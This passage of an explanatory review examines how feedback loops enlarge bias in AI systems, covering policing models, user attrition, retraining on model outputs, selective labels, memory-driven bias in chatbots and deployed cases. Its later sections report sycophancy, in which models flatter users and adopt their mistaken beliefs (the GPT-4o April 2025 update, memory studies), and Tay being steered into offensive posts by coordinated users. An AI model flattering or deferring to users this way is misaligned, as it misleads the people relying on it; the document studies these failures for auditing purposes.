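The correction requires the police to know how likely each patrol was and to visit every area sometimes, because an area they never visit has no records to weight. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people per visit in A and so record more offences there, the corrected urn will reproduce that bias.

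### When badly served users leave

A group can also disappear from the data because its members give up on a product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study a service, such as speech recognition, whose owner retrains it on data from its current users. The expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next according to

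λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the number of users in round t, Rₖ is the average error they experience, ν(Rₖ) is the share who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The owner then retrains the model to minimise the average error over everyone who remains.

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and that the share of each group who leave equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, when departures equal arrivals, and a group with a 30% error rate levels off at about 3,300. Retraining then widens the gap in error rates, because the model has three times as many examples from the group it already serves better.

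Accuracy can diverge even between groups that start out roughly equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups began with the same number of users and similar accuracy. One group then ended up with slightly fewer users by chance, retraining favoured the larger group, and on most runs the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

Whether a small imbalance grows depends on how far retraining shifts errors between groups and how strongly people react. In the paper's simple example, a system gives everyone the same number. Half the users want −1, half want 1, and each user's error is the squared distance from the number they want. The number with the lowest average error is 0, which serves both groups equally. Suppose the share of each group that stays is e^(−R), where R is the group's error, and one group reaches 51% of users. The best number moves to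 0.02, the larger group's error falls from 1 to 0.96, and the smaller group's rises to 1.04. By the next round the larger group has 51.1% of users, and its lead at first grows by about a tenth per round. If the same share of users stayed overall but users reacted half as strongly to changes in error, the lead would instead shrink by about a quarter per round.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, a training method that gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors and doesn't require the owner to know anyone's group. They tested it on an autocomplete system for tweets, using feedback from 1,000 people. For tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect in the simulation, the share who said they would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. If those shares held, the update equation would give twice as many such users in the long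 run for the same number of newcomers. But survey answers may not match what people would do, and the researchers simulated the later rounds.

The method also does not reliably distinguish a badly served minority from mislabelled or malicious examples, since both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

A service's overall error rate can fall because badly served users leave. Suppose 900 users experience a 5% error rate and 100 experience 30%, so the overall rate is 7.5%. If 80 users in the second group leave, the overall rate falls to about 5.5%, although the service has not improved for anyone. An auditor who measured each group separately would have only 20 users left in the second group, so the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The drop in the group's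 size would be a clearer warning than its error rate.

### Retraining on a model's own outputs

A model's outputs can also enter its training data more directly. For example, people post photographs that a model has tagged, and engineers later collect the photographs and tags as training data. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) examine when this feedback amplifies a bias and when the bias stays stable.

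In each round of their procedure, people label m new examples, the current model labels another k, and the engineers retrain on all the data so far. Let δ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. Over many rounds, the data approach a mixture of m human labels to every k model labels. If the data then have an excess bias of e over the human labels, the model has an excess of up to e + δ, and in the worst case

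e = k/(m + k) · (e + δ), which gives e = kδ/m.

Training adds another δ, so the model's own excess bias is at most

e + δ = (m + k)/m · δ.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this limit holds after any number of rounds, provided that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows. The limit is 2δ if half the new labels come from the model and 5δ if 80% do, but there is no limit without new human labels.

The size of δ depends partly on how the model assigns labels. Suppose a dataset of women in hospital uniforms contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will label every woman a nurse. This minimises errors, but adding the labels to the data makes the imbalance worse. A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions will label two thirds of the women nurses and leave the imbalance unchanged.

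The experimental results were mostly consistent with this account. In an image set that was half dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The models also became more accurate because they had more data, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the growing bias.

Gender labels were much less stable. Taori and Hashimoto used pictures of activities, such as cooking, in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. For activities that had more men than women at the start, the labels shifted towards men in the same way.

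For text generation, the researchers compared sampling, which picks words partly at random, with beam search, which looks for the most likely sentence. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase with beam search exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and it was not guaranteed to stay that small.

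In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested a small language model on a harsher version of this loop. They first trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, then retrained it five times on biographies it had generated, discarding the previous batch each time. Their main measure combined the differences between men's and women's true positive rates in recognising 28 professions. When the model completed real biographies from their openings, this measure rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five.

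The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 42.1% to 42.0% in the first round, which supports the paper's claim that bias can grow before ordinary tests show damage. By the fifth round the score had dropped to 32.1%. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gender gap rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, so the evidence for steady growth is rather mixed. The model had also become worse at recognising professions by the fifth round, and the smaller gap was hardly an improvement if accuracy had fallen for everyone.

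### Five places where feedback can act

Urns, departing users and recycled labels are different mechanisms that require different measurements. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback by the part of the system that a decision changes. It also simulates each kind in a recommender system with two groups of users. In most of the simulations, group 1 is more interested than group 2 in the item on offer.

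| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Group 2 fell from 504 to 89 of 1,000 users |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news articles change a reader's opinions | The groups' interests moved further apart |
| Feature | The recorded facts about people | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | An underestimate of group 2's interest disappeared |
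| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from real interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Model | The data used for retraining or testing | An employer sees the work only of people it hired | Errors vanished quickly for group 1 and slowly for group 2 |

In the sampling simulation, group 2 collapsed even though it started as a slight majority. Its members were less interested in the item, so they got fewer recommendations and more of them left. New users then joined each group in proportion to its current size, much as balls are added to an urn in proportion to the colors already there.

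Two of the loops reduced a bias. In the feature simulation, both groups were equally interested, but the recorded interest of group 2 started 0.2 too low. Each new observation was accurate, so the recorded interest gradually approached the true value. In the model simulation, the system began with no useful information and learned about both groups, but it learned much faster about the group it recommended the item to. It learned about group 2 only because random variation sometimes gave a member a high enough score.

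Several feedback loops can run in the same system. A refused loan may discourage an applicant from applying again, affect their finances and leave the lender without a repayment record. An auditor who finds that a gap has grown therefore can't assume that retraining caused it, but can use Pagan and colleagues' classification as a list of other possible causes.

### Offline tests of recommender systems

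Recommender systems constantly retrain on users' reactions to their own recommendations, but most studies test them without this feedback. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used only offline evaluation, which tests a system on stored records without updating it. In online evaluation, the system makes recommendations to live users, and their reactions can feed back into its training. A simulation can imitate this feedback over many rounds.

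Stoecker and colleagues looked for studies that tried to reduce bias and tested the remedy either live or over repeated rounds of simulated feedback. They screened 347 papers and found 24 such studies. Thirteen measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Ten of the 24 studies used live users, and only three of those reported any measure of fairness.

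Stoecker and colleagues point to simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed over many rounds of retraining. A single offline test would have shown only the early success. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) similarly argues that many fairness audits overlook small biases that feedback can enlarge, because they examine a system at only one point in time.

The review covered only a few databases, and 22 of its 24 studies were about recommender systems, so its figures may not describe research on lending or hiring. But they do suggest that a published remedy for bias has probably not been tested under a recommender system's actual operating conditions.

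### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

A lender, like an employer, doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects retraining, because the new data describe only accepted applicants, and auditing, because the auditor usually has the same records as the lender.

Some fairness measures fail when outcomes are known only for accepted people. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women who apply for loans would repay them, and the lender accepts 80 of the men and 50 of the women. The true positive rates are 80% and 50%, so the equal-opportunity gap is 30 percentage points. But the lender's records show repayment only for the applicants it accepted, so the rate calculated from them is 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that an equal-opportunity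 gap measured only among accepted people is always zero. They also prove that for two other common measures, a zero gap among accepted people doesn't guarantee a zero gap among all applicants.

Accuracy figures have a similar weakness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where figures based on released defendants may overstate a program's accuracy if the people it kept in jail would not have reoffended.

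The missing outcomes make some errors last longer than others. If a lender's model is too optimistic about a group, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and can correct the model. If the model is too pessimistic, the lender refuses the loans and gets no evidence that the model was wrong. A training-data bias against a group can therefore persist no matter how many times the model is retrained.

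An auditor can still calculate a range for the true positive rate. Suppose a lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay. The auditor doesn't know how many of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 54/94, or 57% (if all of them would have), to 100% (if none would have). When the ranges for both groups are that wide, the auditor often can't tell which group the lender treats worse.

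Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. This narrows the range but can create a gap of its own. For the share of each group that would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average error of the predictions for those rejected people. Suppose 70% of men and 70% of women would repay, and the predictions are 10 points too low for rejected people of either sex. If the lender rejects 60% of women and 20% of men, the measured shares are 64% for women and 68% for men. The four-point gap comes entirely from equal errors applied to unequal numbers of people.

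The auditor can estimate ε from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, but this fails if the lender has never accepted anyone like them. It is more reliable for the lender to accept some applicants whom the model would refuse, chosen partly at random, and record their outcomes, though the lender loses money when they default. Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning method that encourages such exploration. In partly synthetic tests, it was about as fair as a system with access to every outcome.

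### Checking the assumptions in a real system

These models prove that feedback can preserve or enlarge a bias without any prejudice in the rule that makes decisions. They don't prove that a given system does so, because each result depends on assumptions about how people and institutions behave. An auditor can check many of them:

- The urn assumes that patrols follow the records in exact proportion. The policing example in *FairSense* (2025) instead directs more police to the 50 places with the highest predictions, so a small change in a score near the cut-off can have a large effect.
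- Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people leave because of errors. Where users have no alternative, as with a government benefits system, they may stay however badly it serves them.
- Taori and Hashimoto's limit requires the share of new labels that people supplied, which engineers may not have recorded, and a value of δ that stays the same or falls.
- Any correction for selective labels requires a record of who was refused and how likely each person was to be accepted.

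Changing the assumptions can change the direction of the bias. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older practice that sends officers where recent crimes are densest. Their eight settings varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. Both approaches developed feedback loops. In some settings the loop sent more police to White neighbourhoods, whereas earlier work on Oakland found that it sent more to minority neighbourhoods.

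PredPol had the smallest racial gap in average police share in five of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues conclude that its bias nevertheless grew faster and might be worse in the long run. Their results are less uniform, since hot-spot policing using only the last month's crimes changed fastest on this measure in five settings. PredPol was the most accurate method in half of the settings on the first day, but by the last day hot-spot policing using a year of records was the most accurate in three quarters of them.

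## Experiments on bias that builds up through use

The mathematical models use assumptions about how people react to a system, but experimenters can measure those reactions directly. They can have people work with a biased AI, or fill a chatbot's memory with biased conversations, and compare the results with those of people or chatbots that weren't exposed to the bias.

### People who pick up an AI's bias

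*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one of them, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. The participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a small bias that shrank with practice.

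The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65.3% of new groups as sad. This was probably because the judgements were noisy, matching the correct answer only 63% of the time, so the network made fewer errors by favouring the more common label, as in the earlier example of nurses and doctors. Two further tests supported this explanation. When the researchers took correct labels, switched 3% of them to "sad" and trained the network on the result, its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every group as sad.

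Another 50 people did the task alongside the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They switched in 33% of disagreements. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted toward sad. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. With the network, their initial answers were sad for 50.7% of the groups in the first block of 50 trials and 61.4% in the last.

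Human partners had no such effect. People who saw another person's answers called 51.5% of the groups sad, compared with 50.6% on their own, and chance could explain the difference. They also changed their answers in only 11% of disagreements. The human partners were less biased than the network, calling about 55% of the groups sad, but participants' beliefs about their partner mattered too. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants called only 55.3% of the groups sad in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, the figure was 54.6%.

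In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. During 30 trials with an AI program that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them about equally, so asking users whether an AI has affected their judgement is a poor way to find out.

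One experiment was closer to hiring than those with faces and dots. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced White men in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long such effects last.

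*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments with a similar result, in which people working with a moderately biased AI mirrored its racial preferences almost exactly. This is interaction bias if the AI makes people's decisions more unequal, even when the AI learns nothing. The network in the faces experiment never changed, so an auditor who tested it before the first block and after the last would have got 65% both times, while its users' own answers moved by more than ten points.

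### Biased remarks in long-term memory

A chatbot's long-term memory can change its answers even though the model's parameters stay fixed, because the program adds notes from past conversations to new questions.

In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined six language models with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). In each run, a simulated user asked 100 questions from a test of academic knowledge. Depending on the run, another model rewrote 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the questions to include a prejudiced remark. For example, the user might complain that a colleague over 50 had failed at a task because he was stuck in his old ways, praise a younger colleague who solved it easily, and then ask the original question. The chatbot answered and stored the exchange.

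Every 20 questions, the researchers paused the conversation and ran a paired-input test with 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains, including race, age, religion and income. In one type of scenario, the model predicted salaries for people who were identical except for race. The model could read its memory during the test but not add to it, so testing did not affect the later conversations.

The researchers measured bias by the spread of the groups' average scores. If sₖ is the average score for group k, K is the number of groups and s̄ is the mean of their averages, the measure is

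GBV = √( (1/K) · Σ (sₖ − s̄)² ).

The name stands for "generalized bias variance", although the square root makes it a standard deviation. Before any conversations, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 56.2 to Asian people, 51.5 to White people, 42.3 to Hispanic people and 39.0 to Black people. The mean is 47.3, so the measure is

√( (8.9² + 4.2² + 5.0² + 8.3²) / 4 ) ≈ 6.9.

A value of zero would mean that every group had the same average. The measure ignores direction, so it can rise whichever group gains.

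The 6.9 is training-data bias, because the memory was still empty. DeepSeek's starting value averages about 7.2 across all nine domains. After 80 questions, 30% of which contained biased remarks, it had risen by 5.65 with Mem0, 2.31 with LangMem and 1.72 with Letta. DeepSeek's bias therefore grew by nearly 80% with Mem0 and by about a quarter with Letta.

Susceptibility also varied by model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash changed little even at the highest rate of biased remarks, while the larger models with publicly available parameters, such as DeepSeek, changed more. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, changed less than those larger models, which Ma and colleagues attribute to its weaker ability to pick up cues in its input. If they are right, its stability is not a strong reason to prefer it, just as equal treatment of names is not a strong reason to prefer a résumé screener that cannot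 tell good applicants from bad ones.

In separate runs, the researchers inserted remarks about one kind of group and tested for bias in every domain. Bias rose in 70% of the combinations where the remarks and the test concerned different domains. For example, after remarks that poor people were unreliable, models often penalised racial minorities more heavily in hiring scenarios. Random fluctuation alone would produce increases about half the time, so the 70% is evidence of some spread between domains, but it counts tiny increases along with large ones. Remarks about older workers often reduced other biases instead. Ma and colleagues suggest that these remarks made the models focus on speed and efficiency and pay less attention to traits such as religion.

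The researchers tried two remedies. The simpler was a fixed instruction to ignore stereotypes and judge people only on their qualifications. With LangMem, it reduced the growth in bias by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude Haiku 3. The instruction did not identify which memories were biased, and its effect faded as the conversations continued. It also often made the model overcompensate in favour of disadvantaged groups, which increased the spread between groups again.

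The second remedy, dynamic memory tagging, uses a separate model with no memory of its own to look for bias in the chatbot's memories. If it finds any, it attaches a warning that names the bias and includes instructions for correcting it. According to the paper's introduction, tagging happens before memories are stored, but in the detailed description, the second model checks memories when the chatbot retrieves them. With DeepSeek as the checker, tagging reduced the growth in bias by 43% to 55% across two chatbots and three memory systems. With Llama-3.2-3B as the checker, tagging reduced the growth much less and in some cases increased it. Even with DeepSeek as the checker, tagging only slowed the growth, and DeepSeek's bias with Mem0 still rose by 2.55.

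### What memory systems keep and discard

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, offer a likely reason why memory systems differ so much. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, by simulating a user who expressed a misconception in one conversation and asked a related question in a new one. In the new conversation, the model received either no history, the full transcript of the earlier conversation, or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistaken answer on questions it had answered correctly without history.

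| What GPT-5.2 received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Full transcript | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The notes often included the user's claim but not the assistant's objections to it. In a comparison of conversation styles, Mem0's rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user (43.7%) or argued back (42.1%). Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant argued back, so its notes probably included some of the disagreement. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

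Memory could also correct a model's mistakes. When the user had been right, models that had first given the wrong answer to a moral question switched to the correct one 72% to 87% of the time.

An auditor who pastes old transcripts into a test could therefore miss most of the effect of a product's memory. Bensal and colleagues measured agreement with users and did not compare groups, but a similar process could easily produce a gap between groups. If a manager often says that older workers learn slowly, and the notes keep the remark but leave out the chatbot's objection, the chatbot may later rate older applicants lower.

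*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two problems caused by memory. The first is leakage, in which a memory from one part of a user's life affects an answer about something unrelated. The second is agreement with beliefs stored in memory. The median failure rates were 53% for leakage and 98% for agreement. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

These figures are high partly because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers failed. When only one answer was counted, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the agreement cases instead of 59%. The test is good for comparing models on hard cases, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would run into these problems.

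The study's controls provide better evidence that memory was the cause. When the researchers replaced the memories in 50 agreement cases with memories from other cases, failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. With no memories at all, about 30% of answers still failed, so the models probably had some tendency to agree at release. That figure may include some coincidental agreement, because the automated judge could see the stored beliefs.

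When the program filtered memories more strictly, passing on only those that closely resembled the question, agreement failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate at which models failed to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

### User profiles and real histories

A memory can also lead to unequal treatment just by recording who the user is. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will get a promotion, and the model has to say what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. Kevin is not the user, so the user's circumstances should not affect the answer. The researchers removed nine of the 42 questions because reviewers thought the answers might reasonably vary between people.

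They then put user profiles in the models' memory. The profiles described 30 invented people, each in one version with money and connections and another with fewer advantages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 90.9% of the questions correctly with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 84.9%, 81.6% and 76.6%. Profiles significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always lowering it.

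The direction of the gap was less consistent. Qwen2.5 7B scored higher with disadvantaged profiles, at 65.6% compared with 58.7%, and differences by religion, age and gender also varied between models. With only 33 questions left in the test, each one counted for three percentage points, so the scores without a profile are rather rough.

The models already tended to respond to these profiles at release, but a test with an empty memory would not reveal this tendency, because the model would have no information about the user. Developers can look for it before release with a paired-input test that changes the profile in memory instead of the name on a résumé. They may also be able to reduce it. Fang and colleagues retrained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on 500 examples that favoured answers unaffected by irrelevant profiles. Before retraining, its accuracy was 5.5 points higher with advantaged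 profiles; afterwards, it was 2.3 points higher with disadvantaged ones. The model also became somewhat worse at following instructions.

Invented profiles may not resemble what a real chatbot would store. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real histories from 38 American students, who used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

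| Model | With no history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

As in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, short notes often had a larger effect than the full conversations. However, the notes came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user.

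They also tried unrelated conversations of the same length as each student's history. These raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the change with real histories may have come just from putting a long text before the question. The researchers found no significant differences by users' gender or political views, but 38 people are too few to rule out moderate differences.

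### Changes that occur without memory

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 992 people in a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind. They discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a survey they had completed, and a third's had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and useful, at about the same rate. Without the other two groups, a researcher could easily have attributed these changes to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

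Personalisation did make some difference. The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which would give a memory system more to store. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the difference may have come from its instructions to personalise.

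These results do not contradict the experiments on biased memories, because Akbulut and colleagues measured users' attitudes and behaviour, not whether the chatbot treated groups unequally. They also told the chatbot not to speculate about users' characteristics, which may have limited stereotyping.

### Comparing an empty memory with a filled one

The memory experiments can show that a history caused a change, because the researchers controlled what the model received. They are much weaker evidence of how often such changes happen in ordinary use. At the highest rate Ma and colleagues tested, about 30 of every 100 questions contained a prejudiced remark, and many real users may make far fewer such remarks.

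Short experiments cannot measure long-run rates either. In the faces experiment, the share of "sad" answers rose by about two points per block. At that rate, participants would have matched the network's 65% after two more blocks. But they might have levelled off earlier, or lost the bias by the next day.

An auditor can get closer to ordinary use by running the same questions once with an empty memory and once with realistic histories, preferably from real users who have consented. The histories should pass through the product's own memory system. A third run with unrelated conversations of similar length separates the effect of what users said from the effect of having any history. The auditor should keep the instructions the same throughout and prevent the system from storing the test questions.

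Suppose an auditor tests a hiring assistant with résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent age:

| Memory | Younger applicants recommended | Older applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50% | 48% | 0.96 |
| Unrelated conversations | 50% | 47% | 0.94 |
| Managers' real histories | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |

Of the 12-point gap with real histories, two points were present with an empty memory, one came from having any history, and nine came from what the managers' histories contained. Under the four-fifths rule, the assistant would pass an audit run with an empty memory, but it fails one run with the managers' histories.

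The precision of this test depends heavily on the number of histories. If the effect of memory varies between managers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average from 20 managers has a standard error of at least

10 / √20 ≈ 2.2 points,

however many résumés the auditor uses. The average can also hide a serious problem. If memory adds a 40-point gap for one manager and nothing for the other 19, the average is only two points, so the auditor should report the results for each history as well.

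This test would not detect whether working with the assistant had made the managers themselves more biased. To measure that, the auditor could have managers judge some applicants without its help, once before they start using it and again some months later. A comparison group of managers who don't use the assistant would show how much judgements change over that time anyway.

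## Reports of deployed systems that changed in use

Evidence from deployed products is harder to interpret than evidence from experiments because nobody sets up a comparison in advance. It usually comes from a company explaining a failure, a regulator ruling on a complaint, or journalists who have obtained records. The four cases below are well documented, but none is as simple an example of interaction bias as it first appears.

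### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Within hours, it was posting racially and politically charged remarks. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

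Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of interaction bias, but a chatbot can post an offensive tweet without having learned anything. It may only be repeating a sentence at a user's request, which it could already do when it launched. Learning is a better explanation if the chatbot later says something similar to a person who didn't ask for it.

Tay seems to have both repeated users' words and learned from them. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began by parroting users and later generated offensive remarks of its own. A Microsoft spokesperson told the magazine that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like repetition than learning. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The apology did not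 identify the vulnerability or give the number of tweets that only repeated a user's words.

Even the remarks Tay generated itself do not prove that it learned from users. Microsoft had trained it on public data, which may have contained similar remarks, and hostile users may just have found the questions that brought them out. If so, the remarks reflected latent training-data bias. Microsoft could have tested for this by sending the same hostile messages to a fresh copy of Tay and to the copy that had spent a day on Twitter, then comparing the answers.

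Before releasing Tay, Microsoft built filters, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions. It had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. A more hostile test might have shown that Tay would repeat what users told it to, since that required no learning. A monthly audit would have come far too late, because Tay averaged more than one tweet every two seconds, even if its tweets were spread over two full days.

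### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

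OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings contributed to the model's sycophancy. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes such as those involving memory and newer data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

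A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has the rest, training favours the frank answer only when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, which means w < 1/3.

Raising the weight of the ratings from 30% to 35% would therefore make training favour flattery, even though neither signal had changed.

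OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed in the real update. Retraining the model without the ratings would give a better estimate. The company also saw cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

The checks before release failed for different reasons. The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just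 been trained to get good ratings. Sariola and colleagues' hiring models had a similar problem when the test labels contained the same age bias as the training labels.

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic from its first day, so a test of the frozen model could have detected the problem. A yearly audit would probably have missed it, because this version was in full use for only a few days. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in less than a year. It did not proactively announce this one because it expected the change to be subtle, so an auditor who waited for an announcement would have had no reason to run a new test.

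None of this is evidence of a disparity between groups. Tay's racist tweets singled out groups of people, whereas OpenAI described a model that was too agreeable with users in general. A fairness audit could have found that it flattered men and women equally. The model learned a skew from its users, which is not in itself interaction bias. The same process could produce interaction bias if groups rated answers differently. For example, if men supplied 80% of the ratings and preferred a different kind of answer from women, training on those ratings would tend to make the model suit men better.

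### Job adverts

The delivery of job adverts is harder to classify, because a gap between how many men and women see an advert can come from the training data, from users' clicks or from the price of advertising. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser intended it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. The researchers traced this to price. Many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those aged 25 to 34 (according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute), so showing an advert to them costs more. An algorithm that tries to get the most views for the advertiser's money will show the advert to more men.

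Suppose a view by a man costs 4 cents and a view by a woman costs 5 cents. Spending $500 on each group buys 12,500 views by men and 10,000 by women. If the two groups are the same size, the impact ratio is 0.8 even though the advertiser spent the same on both. An algorithm that only minimised cost would buy only views by men until they ran out or became more expensive than views by women.

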